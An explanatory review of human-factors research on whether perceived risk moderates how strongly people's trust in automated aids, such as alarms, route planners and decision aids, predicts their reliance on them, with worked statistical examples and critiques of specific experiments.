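# Perceived risk as a moderator between trust and reliance on automated aids

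## Trust, reliance and risk, and what it means for one to moderate another

An automated aid is a machine or program that takes over part of a person's task, such as an autopilot, a smoke alarm, a route planner, or software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan. People tend to use the aids they trust, but they sometimes ignore aids they say they trust and follow aids they say they doubt. Researchers have proposed risk as one reason. How much a person stands to lose may change how strongly their trust affects whether they use the aid.

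A driver's car has a collision warning that beeps when a sensor detects an obstacle ahead. On a clear morning it beeps, and the driver looks up, sees an empty road and drives on. Because they can see the road, their opinion of the device makes no difference. The next day the same driver, with the same opinion of the device, hears the same beep in thick fog. Whether they brake might now depend on that opinion. Alternatively, having more to lose might make them wary of leaving anything to a machine, or being unable to see the road might make them rely on the warning more.

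Perceived risk is a moderator if it changes how strongly trust predicts use. It might instead only raise or lower use for everyone, or have neither effect. People who write about trust and risk often confuse these two effects. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) noted in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* that definitions of trust repeatedly include risk, although its role remains unclear.

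Relying on an automated aid too much or too little can have bad results. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later work builds on, give examples of both. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in an aid and what the aid can do. The crew trusted their system too much, and the mill operators trusted theirs too little. Reliance can be well or badly calibrated in the same way, since people can use an aid more or less than its capabilities warrant.

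### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an aid will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire, for instance by asking how much people agree with "I am wary of the system". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's output or leaving a task to it, and researchers measure it by observing what people do.

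Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. A pilot may trust an aid and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a commuter who says they trust the navigation system to find the best way through rush hour but stays on the usual road. Conversely, someone who has little trust in a streaming service's film suggestions may still play the top one, because a dull film wastes only an evening. Lee and See cite experimental work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more willing to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred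 the automated one.

People can also verify an aid's output, rather than simply obey or ignore it, by checking it against other information before acting, as the driver does by glancing at the road after the beep. Experimenters often count less verification as more reliance. Fog interferes with this measure because a driver who cannot see the road cannot check much, even if they want to.

### Alarms, information and decisions

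An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of user behaviour, following Joachim Meyer's work in 2001. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds, as when a driver brakes at a beep. Reliance, in the narrow sense, means carrying on as normal while the alarm is silent, as when a driver keeps up speed in fog because nothing has beeped.

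The split matters because different errors damage different behaviours. In an experiment reported in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people performed a flight task while a signalling system ran alongside it. Of the two behaviours, the rate of false alarms affected only compliance, and the rate of misses affected only reliance in the narrow sense. An effect of risk on one behaviour therefore need not hold for the other.

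Aids also differ in how much of the thinking they take over. Information automation gathers or analyses information, for example by showing the driver an outline of the car ahead in fog. Decision automation recommends or selects an action, for example by giving the driver a message to brake. Some automation goes further and carries out the action itself, such as applying the brakes.

Lee and See point out that when automation acts, people can observe its performance only by handing the task over, so someone who stops using it gets little evidence that could restore their trust. A small early difference in trust between two people can therefore grow into a large difference in use. A driver who ignores an information display's advice, by contrast, can still compare the display with the road and keep learning how good it is.

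### Risk, stakes and perceived risk

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. By this definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €20,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing €200 carry the same risk, €20. An experimenter can therefore raise risk by making harm either more likely or more severe, but people may respond differently to these two changes.

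Stakes are how much is lost if the decision goes wrong, as set by the situation or the experimenter. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person judges the harmful outcome to be. The two can differ widely. A driver who has crossed a foggy bridge for years may feel calm where a visitor is terrified, and a student in a laboratory may not care about a penalty that the experimenter thought severe. In Wisniewski and colleagues' account, actual risk determines whether a person ought to use the aid, but only perceived risk can influence whether they do.

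The place of perceived risk in a theory of trust is less settled. In Lee and See's model, trust combines with perceived risk, workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the aid to form the intention to rely. That description leaves open whether risk adds to the effect of trust or multiplies it.

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on current circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the aid or knowledge about it. They placed perceived risk in the situational layer, which suggests that risk alters trust and trust then alters reliance. This differs from moderation, in which risk changes how strongly trust affects reliance. Erchov (2017), in *Reconceptualizing Trust*, reversed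 the usual order and modelled trust as the result of an interaction between goal importance, reliance and uncertainty.

### Trust against a threshold of risk

The most explicit rule for how trust and risk together affect behaviour comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being willing involves no risk until the person acts on it, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee and will take the blame if it goes wrong. In the model, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and act on their trust only if it is greater than that risk.

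This is trust as an intention, which comes after the attitude that Lee and See call trust. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two by proposing that people weigh the attitude against perceived risk to form the intention. Below, "trust" still refers to the attitude.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, perceived risk excludes everything that concerns the party one might trust. For the driver, the fog, the speed and the children in the back seat count towards perceived risk, while the sensor's record of false alarms counts towards trust. With automated aids, internal risk comes from the aid itself, such as low reliability, and external risk comes from the surroundings, such as fog. Only external risk is perceived risk in their sense. Separating the two helps researchers avoid measuring distrust twice, which happens when a questionnaire asks how risky it felt to follow the aid, because people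 who distrust the aid will answer "very".

The model also explains why behaviour alone is poor evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but cooperates just as a trusting person would, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Mayer and colleagues also treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk, which fits the practice of treating verification as a sign of low reliance.

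Applying the model to machines requires caution, because Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in a party that the truster sees as acting by its own will. They say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. A collision warning, like the weather, has no will of its own. Lee and See reply that automation at least embodies its designers' intentions, and that people often attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway.

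Under the threshold rule, how well trust predicts reliance depends on perceived risk. Suppose trust and perceived risk are on the same scale from 0 to 10, and five people's trust in an aid is 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. When perceived risk is 2, all five use the aid, so their trust scores don't help predict who will. When perceived risk is 5.5, only the two most trusting people use it, so trust predicts behaviour perfectly. When perceived risk is 8, nobody uses it, and trust again doesn't help predict who will.

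Average reliance falls throughout, while the link between trust and reliance first appears and then disappears. Two laboratories that each compared "low" with "high" risk could therefore get opposite results from this rule because they picked different levels. Real people won't follow the rule so neatly, since they differ in how they weigh trust and risk, and no one measures the two in the same unit.

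### What a moderator does

A moderator is a variable that changes the strength or direction of the relation between two others. Lee and See describe an example from research on car navigation aids. The aid's errors reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, so familiarity with the city moderated the effect of errors on reliance.

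For trust, risk and reliance, the usual statistical model is

Reliance = b0 + b1 Trust + b2 Risk + b3 (Trust × Risk)

Suppose risk is 0 on a clear road and 1 in fog. Then b0 is reliance on a clear road for someone with a trust score of zero, and b1 is how much reliance rises there with each extra point of trust. In fog, that increase is b1 + b3, so the test of moderation is whether b3 differs from zero. If b3 is zero, reliance rises with trust at the same rate in both conditions, however much fog changes reliance overall.

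Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Three equally large groups of drivers have different trust scores, and reliance is the share of warnings at which they brake immediately. In the first case, fog lowers reliance but does not change the slope of reliance on trust.

| Trust (0–10) | Clear road | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 55% | 35% |
| 8 | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 55% | 35% |

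Each additional point of trust raises reliance by 5 percentage points, both on the clear road and in the fog. The coefficients are b0 = 30, b1 = 5, b2 = −20 and b3 = 0. Fog lowers reliance by 20 percentage points at every level of trust, which statisticians call a main effect of risk. The next example changes only the fog column.

| Trust (0–10) | Clear road | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
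| 5 | 55% | 55% |
| 8 | 70% | 85% |
| Average | 55% | 55% |

In fog, the slope doubles from 5 points to 10, so b3 = 5. Distrustful drivers brake less often, trusting drivers brake more often, and the average stays the same. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that risk made no difference.

Because the equation contains an interaction, b2 is the effect of fog on a driver whose trust is exactly zero. No driver in the second table has zero trust, so its b2 of −25 should not be read as a large overall drop in reliance. The effect of fog at any level of trust is b2 + b3 × Trust, or −25 + 5 × Trust. Fog therefore lowers reliance by 15 points at a trust of 2, has no effect at 5 and raises reliance by 15 points at 8. Many researchers subtract the average trust score from each person's score before they fit the model, so that b2 becomes the effect of risk on a person of average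 trust.

However the data are coded, a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. If nearly all drivers brake at every warning in fog, the slope in fog has to be close to flat, even if trust still affects how readily each of them brakes.

### Mediation is a different claim

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. Suppose a run of false alarms lowers drivers' trust by 2 points, and each point of lost trust lowers compliance by 5 percentage points. The false alarms then lower compliance by 10 percentage points through their effect on trust. Trust is the mediator, and risk isn't needed to explain the effect.

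Many theories of automation treat trust as a mediator, but the evidence has been mixed. Chancey noted in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* that several studies which accounted for the time order of the variables had failed to confirm this role.

Risk can enter such a chain in two ways. One is to come first. For example, fog makes the driver doubt the sensor, so trust falls by 2 points, which lowers compliance by 10. Trust then mediates the effect of risk, and the slope between trust and compliance does not change.

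Alternatively, risk can change the strength of a later link, the one from trust to compliance. With the slopes from the second table, the same 2-point loss of trust lowers compliance by 10 points on a clear road and by 20 in fog. Statisticians call this moderated mediation, a term that appears in the full title of Chancey's (2016) dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*. In Chancey and Handley's experiment, which tested for this pattern, trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance only in the high-risk group.

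### What the experiments tested

Researchers have drawn four views from the experiments. The first is that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake, which means that b3 is positive. The second is that higher stakes reduce average reliance. The third is that danger increases average reliance. The fourth is that the direction of the effect depends on whether the risk comes from the aid or its surroundings.

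Many studies cited as evidence of moderation tested only whether risk changes average reliance, and some did not measure reliance at all. Lyons and Stokes (2012) compared how much people relied on a map and on a human adviser when choosing a route for a military convoy under different levels of risk. Lyons and Stokes did not measure trust in either source, as Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn pointed out in *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), so their study cannot show whether risk changes how strongly trust predicts reliance.

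Pearson and colleagues then ran a similar task with 126 students and had the opposite gap. The students chose a route, but the analysis left that choice out and predicted their trust ratings from perceived risk, workload and general willingness to trust. Pearson and colleagues recommended measuring trust and reliance in the same study. Satterfield, in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, likewise began by comparing trust in an autonomous teammate between low and high risk. That comparison tests a main effect on trust and does not estimate b3.

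Moderation can be hard to detect even when a study measures trust, reliance and risk. If all the participants trust the aid about equally, there is too little variation in trust to estimate its slope well in either risk condition. Comparing two slopes is also harder than detecting one. With participants split evenly between low and high risk, and trust equally spread in both groups, the standard error of b3 is twice that of a single trust slope fitted to everyone, so matching that slope's precision takes four times as many people. In a sample of 40 or 60, failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that there isn't one.

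## The view that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake

A student in a laboratory monitors a simulated control room, and an automated aid reports that a pump has failed. Checking the pump's readings takes ten tedious seconds, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the student. A student who trusts the aid accepts its report, and one who distrusts it will often do the same to avoid the effort of checking. An experimenter who counts accepted reports therefore sees high reliance from both students, and their trust scores predict almost nothing about how much they rely on the aid.

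Suppose each mistake now costs €1, and a student would pay 10 cents to avoid the effort of a check. Checking is then worthwhile only for students who believe the aid is wrong more than one time in ten, so they start checking while the others keep accepting its reports. Students' opinions of the aid now predict who relies on it, even though those opinions haven't changed. In the equation for moderation, b1 is therefore close to zero and b3 is positive.

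Lee and See's definition of trust seems to support this view because it includes the possibility of harm. If nothing can go wrong for the user, a trust questionnaire arguably measures only the user's opinion of the aid. But the definition can also make the view impossible to refute. If a study found that trust predicted reliance with nothing at stake, a defender could reply that the participants must have felt something was at stake. Researchers can test the view only if they accept the same questionnaire as a measure of trust at every level of risk.

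### A flight task and the threat of a longer session

The main experimental support comes from Chancey and Handley's flight-task study. Each of the 88 participants worked with two signalling systems, one that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for the others.

The experimenters told half of the participants, the high-risk group, that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay. The low-risk group heard no such warning. "High risk" here means the prospect of wasted time, not danger.

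Participants rated their trust on three factors from Lee and See: performance (what the system does), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). A pilot who thinks an alarm is often wrong but believes it exists to keep the aircraft safe would rate trust low on performance and high on purpose.

In the dissertation on this experiment, Chancey argued that a system's errors affect behaviour through trust only when the person faces a clear choice about whether to depend on the system and recognises that the choice involves risk. An alarm creates a clear choice because the person has to respond or ignore it, whereas silence arguably doesn't because the person just keeps flying. Chancey therefore expected trust to mediate the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not the effect of misses on reliance in the narrow sense.

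The results mostly fitted this view. In the high-risk group, false alarms affected compliance through trust in the system's purpose, and reliance in the narrow sense through trust in its process. Neither indirect effect was significant in the low-risk group. Chancey also found signs that false alarms first changed trust in the system's performance, which then affected the other trust factors and, through them, behaviour.

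Trust did not mediate the effect of misses. Chancey and Handley tested this with a Bayesian analysis, which can give evidence for the absence of an effect as well as its presence, and the result favoured absence.

One result does not fit well with Chancey's two conditions. If silence presents no clear choice, trust should not affect what people do during silence, whether false alarms or misses have damaged that trust. Yet in the high-risk group, trust in the system's process mediated an effect of false alarms on that behaviour. Perhaps false alarms are hard to overlook and make people think about how the system works, while someone busy flying can fail to notice a miss.

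### How a conditional indirect effect works

Statisticians call an effect like those in the high-risk group a conditional indirect effect. It is indirect because it operates through trust, and conditional because its size may depend on risk. Hayes and Preacher (2013) describe the general method, conditional process modelling, as estimating the paths through which one variable affects another and how the size of those effects depends on moderators.

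To calculate one, a researcher first estimates how much false alarms change trust:

Trust = a0 + a × False alarms

The researcher then estimates how much trust changes compliance when the rate of false alarms stays the same:

Compliance = b0 + b1 Trust + b2 Risk + b3 (Trust × Risk) + c × False alarms

The last term allows for people who respond less simply because they have noticed that many alarms are false, whatever their trust. Multiplying the effect of false alarms on trust by the effect of trust on compliance gives the indirect effect:

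Indirect effect = a × (b1 + b3 × Risk)

Suppose that moving from the 90% system to the 60% system lowers trust by 3 points, and that each point of trust raises compliance by 1 percentage point at low risk and by 4 at high risk. The extra false alarms then lower compliance through trust by 3 percentage points at low risk and by 12 at high risk. The difference between the two indirect effects is a × b3 = −3 × 3 = −9 percentage points.

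Researchers usually judge the precision of an indirect effect by randomly resampling their data thousands of times and recalculating the effect each time. This gives an interval of plausible values. If the interval excludes zero, they call the effect significant.

A variable can have an indirect effect even when its overall effect seems to be zero. In Chancey and Handley's experiment, false alarms made no detectable difference to reliance in the narrow sense, yet they affected it indirectly through trust in the system's process. This can happen when two effects oppose each other. Frequent false alarms might make people doubt how the system works, so that they check more when it is silent, but might also convince them that such a sensitive system would never miss a real fault, so that they check less. Alternatively, the overall effect may exist but be too noisy to detect.

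The indirect effect is the product of two links, so it can grow when either link grows. People who faced a longer session may have paid more attention to the alarms, so that each false alarm lowered their trust more. The indirect effect would then be larger at high risk even if a point of trust affected compliance equally in both groups. A larger indirect effect therefore doesn't establish by itself that the link between trust and behaviour changes with risk, as the view that trust guides reliance only when something is at stake requires.

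### Whether the two risk groups differ

An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even if it is the same size in both. The following invented estimates illustrate this by showing how much false alarms change compliance through trust, in percentage points. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 4.

| | Indirect effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | −10 | −18 to −2 |
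| Low-risk group | −6 | −14 to +2 |
| Difference | −4 | −15 to +7 |

The effect is significant in the high-risk group but not in the low-risk group. However, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²). The data are compatible with no difference, and even with a larger effect at low risk.

*An Index and Test of Linear Moderated Mediation* (2015) gives a direct test. The index is the change in the indirect effect when the moderator rises by one unit. With two risk groups, it is the difference between their indirect effects, or a × b3 in the equations above. If its interval excludes zero, the data support moderated mediation.

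The abstracts of Chancey's dissertation and of the later article by Chancey and Handley both describe effects that appeared only under high risk. Neither abstract reports a test of the difference between the groups, or Bayesian evidence that trust had no effect in the low-risk group. The article does give that kind of evidence for misses.

The design also made it easy to miss a real effect at low risk. Each participant faced only one level of risk and one type of error, so if the groups were equal in size, only 22 participants had a false-alarm-prone system and no threat of a longer session. If the true effect were the same size in the high-risk and low-risk groups, and each group had a 50% chance of showing a significant result, the effect would be significant in the high-risk group alone 25% of the time.

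The high-risk effects are harder to attribute to chance. Three trust factors and two behaviours give six possible paths from false alarms to behaviour, and two were significant. If there were no real effects and the six tests were independent, two or more would reach significance about 3% of the time. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that trust mattered when participants stood to lose time, but much weaker evidence that it mattered less when they didn't.

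### Experiments that did not vary risk

Supporters of the view also point to experiments in which nobody manipulated risk and trust failed to carry the effect of an alarm's errors. Bustamante (2009) looked for such an effect with structural equation models, which estimate several paths between variables at once. The models gave little evidence that trust mediated the effect of an alarm's characteristics on people's responses, according to Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*

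Wiczorek and Manzey then ran their own experiment, in which 56 people worked in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while monitoring containers of finished product. A red light warned that a container's contents were faulty, and participants decided whether to repair it. They could not check whether the alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

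Participants practised on 100 containers, with a sound marking each wrong response, then estimated how reliable the alarms were and rated their trust in them. Next, they did two 13-minute blocks of both tasks together and rated their trust again between the blocks. Wiczorek and Manzey analysed behaviour in the second block and the trust ratings from just before it.

How often people responded to alarms correlated at 0.65 with perceived reliability and at 0.35 with trust, and perceived reliability and trust correlated at 0.30. Wiczorek and Manzey found no mediation by trust. The three correlations imply that, with perceived reliability held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in trust goes with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations in responding. Multiplying that by 0.30 gives an indirect effect of perceived reliability through trust of about 0.05, out of a total of 0.65. The 0.17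 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the true value could be zero or more than twice as large.

This is poor support for the idea that trust matters only when something is at stake, because the participants had something at stake. They received €7 plus a performance-based bonus of up to €8, and they lost two points for every wrong decision about a container. If stakes were enough to make trust guide behaviour, trust should have accounted for more of the effect.

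The proposed explanation, that distrustful people follow an aid because checking takes too much effort, doesn't fit this experiment either, since nobody could check the alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people who cannot verify an alarm rely less on trust and more on working out the most efficient strategy. Their participants responded to over 90% of alarms when 70% or 90% were true. When alarms were less reliable, the share they responded to was about the share they believed were true.

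That was only roughly efficient. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two. When 30% of alarms are true, repairing every flagged container loses an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while ignoring every alarm gains 0.8, so a person who cared only about points would never have responded.

The trust ratings may also have mainly measured how predictable the alarms were, which is how Wiczorek and Manzey interpret them. The ratings were lowest when half of the alarms were true, and higher when most were true or most were false. Someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false can be confident about what an alarm means and still ignore it. Such people have fairly high trust scores and low compliance, which weakens the correlation between the two at any level of risk.

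The statistical method is also a problem. Wiczorek and Manzey used the causal steps approach, an older method that infers mediation from a series of separate significance tests instead of estimating the indirect effect. Igartua and Hayes (2021), in *Mediation, Moderation, and Conditional Process Analysis*, list reliance on this approach among the confusions that sometimes arise in published research.

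*The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015) is a possible counterexample. Its 44 participants did a flight task with a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The experimenters did not vary risk. They measured trust halfway through the session to test whether it predicted later behaviour.

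Trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system. It mediated neither the effect of reliability on reaction time nor any effect of the type of error. Chancey (2013) had already described this experiment in a master's thesis with the same title, so the thesis and the article count as one piece of evidence.

If trust guided behaviour only under a threat like that of a longer session, it should not have influenced behaviour here. A defender of this view could reply that people in experiments usually want to do well, so the participants had something to lose. That is plausible, but it is equally true of the low-risk group in Chancey and Handley's experiment, which also had about 44 members. If wanting to do well was enough to make trust matter in the earlier experiment, it should have been enough in the later one. The earlier experiment analysed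 overall agreement with the system, whereas the later one separated compliance from reliance in the narrow sense. Even with that difference, the earlier result makes it hard to defend the claim that trust guides behaviour only when something is at stake, but it leaves open whether trust matters more when the stakes are higher.

Other studies have found a strong link between trust and reliance without comparing levels of risk. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment on an aid that advised people on manoeuvres. Trust and compliance correlated at 0.59 among people who saw the aid's confidence level and at 0.67 among those who did not. But people who complied more also manoeuvred more safely, so good results with the aid may have raised their trust, rather than trust leading them to comply.

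Research on automated driving is mixed too. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) cites several studies in which trust correlated with how much drivers monitored the car and others in which it did not.

### The threshold rule with a whole population

Under Mayer and colleagues' threshold rule, higher stakes could strengthen the link between trust and reliance without changing how anyone uses their trust. The following hypothetical illustration extends the earlier example of five people to a whole population.

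Suppose that trust follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person relies on the aid if their trust is above a threshold r, and greater risk raises r. Let p be the share of people above the threshold, and let φ(r) be the height of the normal curve at r. The correlation between trust and reliance is then

φ(r) / √(p(1 − p))

The numerator is the covariance between trust and reliance. The denominator is the standard deviation of reliance, a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" for a share p of people. The standard deviation of trust is 1, so it drops out.

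| Threshold r | Share who rely | Correlation between trust and reliance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 0.36 |
| −1 | 84% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| +1 | 16% | 0.66 |
| +2 | 2% | 0.36 |

Trust fully determines whether each person relies on the aid at every threshold, but the correlation between trust and reliance is low when nearly everyone is on the same side of the threshold. Raising the threshold from −2 to −1 lowers reliance by 14 percentage points and nearly doubles the correlation, so a single experiment could find both effects of higher risk.

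Extreme risk again weakens the link between trust and reliance. As the threshold rises from 0 to +2, reliance falls from 50% to 2% and the correlation falls by more than half. Similarly, if a mistake in the pump example cost the student €100 instead of €1, checking would be worthwhile for anyone who thought the aid was wrong more than one time in a thousand. That is nearly everyone, so trust scores would again be weak predictors of who checks.

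An experimenter could also happen to compare thresholds of −1 and +1. Reliance would fall from 84% to 16%, but the correlation would be 0.66 in both conditions, so a test of moderation would show no effect even though risk had greatly changed people's behaviour.

Random influences also affect people's real decisions. If these vary as much as trust does, every correlation in the table shrinks by about 30% for the same share of people relying, so 0.80 becomes 0.56. Risk may also lower trust itself, as Ebinger and colleagues found among drivers in a simulator. Lowering everyone's trust by one unit has the same effect on reliance as raising the threshold by one unit.

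Whether risk moderates the effect of trust on reliance can depend on the statistical model, as the illustration shows. In the linear equation for moderation, the slope of reliance on trust equals φ(r). It rises from 0.05 at a threshold of −2 to 0.24 at −1, so b3 is positive. Probit regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how much trust shifts a person's underlying inclination to rely. With random variation added to the rule, the estimated effect of trust in a probit model would be the same at every threshold, so there would be no interaction with risk.

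The view can mean two things. Trust may always influence people, but its influence may be hard to see when nearly everyone relies on the aid. Or people may ignore their trust when they have nothing to lose. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need a condition with nothing at stake in which only about half of the participants rely on the aid. Making the aid's advice almost effortless to check might achieve this. If trust still failed to predict who checked, people would seem to be ignoring it.

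Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment partly meets this requirement. Response rates differed widely between their five groups, so trust's small role was not due to nearly everyone responding. But participants were working for a bonus, so the experiment did not test what people do when they have nothing to lose.

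## The view that higher stakes make people rely less

A hospital infusion pump calculates its delivery rate from the prescription. A nurse who trusts the pump lets it run when it is delivering saline, but checks the rate by hand when it is delivering morphine. The nurse trusts the pump equally in both cases but relies on it less for morphine, because a wrong dose can kill, whereas a slightly wrong dose of saline rarely matters.

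On this view, most people behave like the nurse. When an error would do harm, they want to check for themselves, however much they say they trust the aid. Average reliance falls as the stakes rise, so risk has a negative effect on reliance for a person of average trust. This view implies nothing about b3, the moderation term.

People could have two motives for relying less on an aid when the stakes are higher. Someone who wants to catch errors will check the aid's advice and use it if they find none. Someone who is unwilling to leave a serious matter to a machine will avoid the aid even when they know it does better than a person.

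### Driving hazards and money to lose

Perkins and colleagues (2010) gave people a route-planning task with an automated planner and used a cover story to vary the hazards on the road. Participants relied on the planner less when the story made driving more dangerous, though the danger was imaginary. They studied only behaviour, so it is unclear from this result whether people who trusted the planner cut back as much as people who didn't.

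Satterfield, Baldwin, de Visser and Shaw (2017) gave each of 30 participants $50 before a seven-minute air-defence simulation. Participants who scored below a set standard stood to lose $10 in the low-risk group and $40 in the high-risk group. The researchers chose $40 because earlier work suggested that people become averse to losses at about that amount.

In the task Shaw (2022) describes in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, enemy targets flew towards a no-fly zone. The participant guarded the area on the right with four drones, while an autonomous teammate guarded the area on the left with four more. Participants could also destroy targets in the teammate's area. The researchers counted these interventions as a behavioural sign of low trust, though in this report's terms the interventions measured reliance.

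Participants with $40 at stake intervened more often than those with $10. Fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone in the $40 group, but that group did not score significantly higher.

The scoring rules may explain this. A red enemy, the more valuable of two kinds, earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed it in the teammate's area, but 30 if the participant did. If it reached the no-fly zone, 30 points were deducted. Intervening therefore gained 60 points when the teammate would have let the enemy through, and lost 20 when the teammate would have destroyed it, so three needless interventions cancelled out one useful one. The ratio was the same for the less valuable enemies, for which all the amounts were half as large.

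Intervening therefore raised a participant's expected score only if the teammate had less than a 75% chance of destroying the target, assuming the participant was sure to hit it and had no better use for the drone. If participants often intervened when the teammate was likely to succeed alone, they could have kept more enemies out without raising their score.

Shaw concludes that people in high-risk situations may rely on automation too little and add to their own workload for no benefit. The evidence for "no benefit" is weak. More enemies got through the teammate's area than through the participant's, so some of the help was probably useful. If the two groups were equal in size, each had only 15 people. With groups that small, a difference in scores would need to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

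Higher stakes may also have made participants work harder at everything. Someone who clears their own area quickly has drones to spare, and may use them in the teammate's area while being just as willing to depend on the teammate. An experimenter could separate effort from reliance by giving participants a way to work harder that did not involve taking over the teammate's job.

Satterfield also ran two studies of risk and trust in automation for a dissertation. As Satterfield had predicted, people's trust fell after the automation failed during training. Results were mixed on whether trust falls as risk rises, which Satterfield had also predicted. The first study involved the same researchers as the 2017 experiment and also compared an autonomous teammate under low and high risk, so the two may share data and should not count as independent findings.

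If trust means an attitude, mixed results for trust are compatible with the view, because a nurse can check a morphine dose without thinking any worse of the pump. They would count against the view if Satterfield, like Shaw, used interventions to measure trust, because interventions reflect reliance.

### A ramp at 70 metres

Hoesterey and Onnasch used virtual reality to expose people to something closer to a physical threat than losing $40, while keeping them safe. Participants wore a headset and walked around a real room, which they saw as a transmitter station on another planet. In each trial a small capsule took them to a frozen "information cloud" in a tall mast. They had to extend a ramp from the capsule, walk out along it and reset the cloud by hand.

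The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions could destroy it unless the participant first coated it with the right alloy. If they chose the wrong one, the ramp began to crack. If they did not hurry back, it broke and they fell for a second and a half before the picture faded to white, so they did not experience hitting the ground.

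Participants had to diagnose the atmosphere to choose an alloy. They could read four gauges on a control panel, and an automated aid also tested the air. For 31 participants, the aid was information automation, which reported whether something was abnormal and whether the cause was chemical or energetic. This cut the possible conditions from six to three. The other 34 had decision automation, which named the exact condition and listed the liquids to mix.

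Both aids were always right, though participants did not know this. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety.

Each participant completed 16 trials at each height, in alternating blocks of four. The main measure of verification was the share of necessary gauges that a participant read. Participants needed to read two gauges to confirm an abnormal condition and all four to confirm that everything was normal. Someone who read only one of the two gauges for an abnormal condition scored 50% on that trial.

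Participants rated the walk as riskier at 70 metres, although their ratings fell during the session. Height had no detectable effect on trust, whether participants completed an 11-item questionnaire or gave a percentage. Early in the session, users of decision automation trusted their aid less than users of information automation did, but by the end both groups trusted their aids highly.

Trust did not change with height, but users of decision automation checked more, reading a larger share of the necessary gauges at 70 metres than at half a metre. Users of information automation read about the same share at both heights. In an analysis of variance, Hoesterey and Onnasch found that this interaction between risk and type of automation was only narrowly significant (F(1, 63) = 4.17, where the 5% threshold is about 3.99).

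As the session went on and the aid kept being right, users of decision automation checked it less. Being at 70 metres rather than half a metre also slowed this decline.

Decision times followed a similar pattern. Participants took longer at 70 metres, mainly because of the decision automation group, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.051).

Even at 70 metres, users of decision automation checked less than users of information automation. Increasing the height from half a metre to 70 metres reduced the gap between the groups by about a quarter, from 0.94 to 0.69 standard deviations. Many earlier experiments have found that people check less when an aid gives them a finished answer. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest that these experiments, most of which involved no risk, overestimate how much checking declines in real workplaces.

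The two kinds of aid differed in how much checking users could skip, so the interaction does not show that people treat them differently when in danger. When information automation indicated a chemical problem, users still had to read two gauges to tell which of three conditions it was. They could safely skip gauges only when the aid indicated that all was normal. They therefore had little room to check less at half a metre, which limited how much their checking could increase at 70 metres. Users of decision automation could skip every gauge on every trial.

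### What the extra checking can show

The aids never failed, so extra checking could not make anyone who followed them more accurate. Height had no detectable effect on the share of correct diagnoses, but it made trials longer. With decision automation, the average trial took 38.7 seconds at half a metre and 42.6 seconds at 70 metres, though part of the difference may be due to slower walking on the high ramp.

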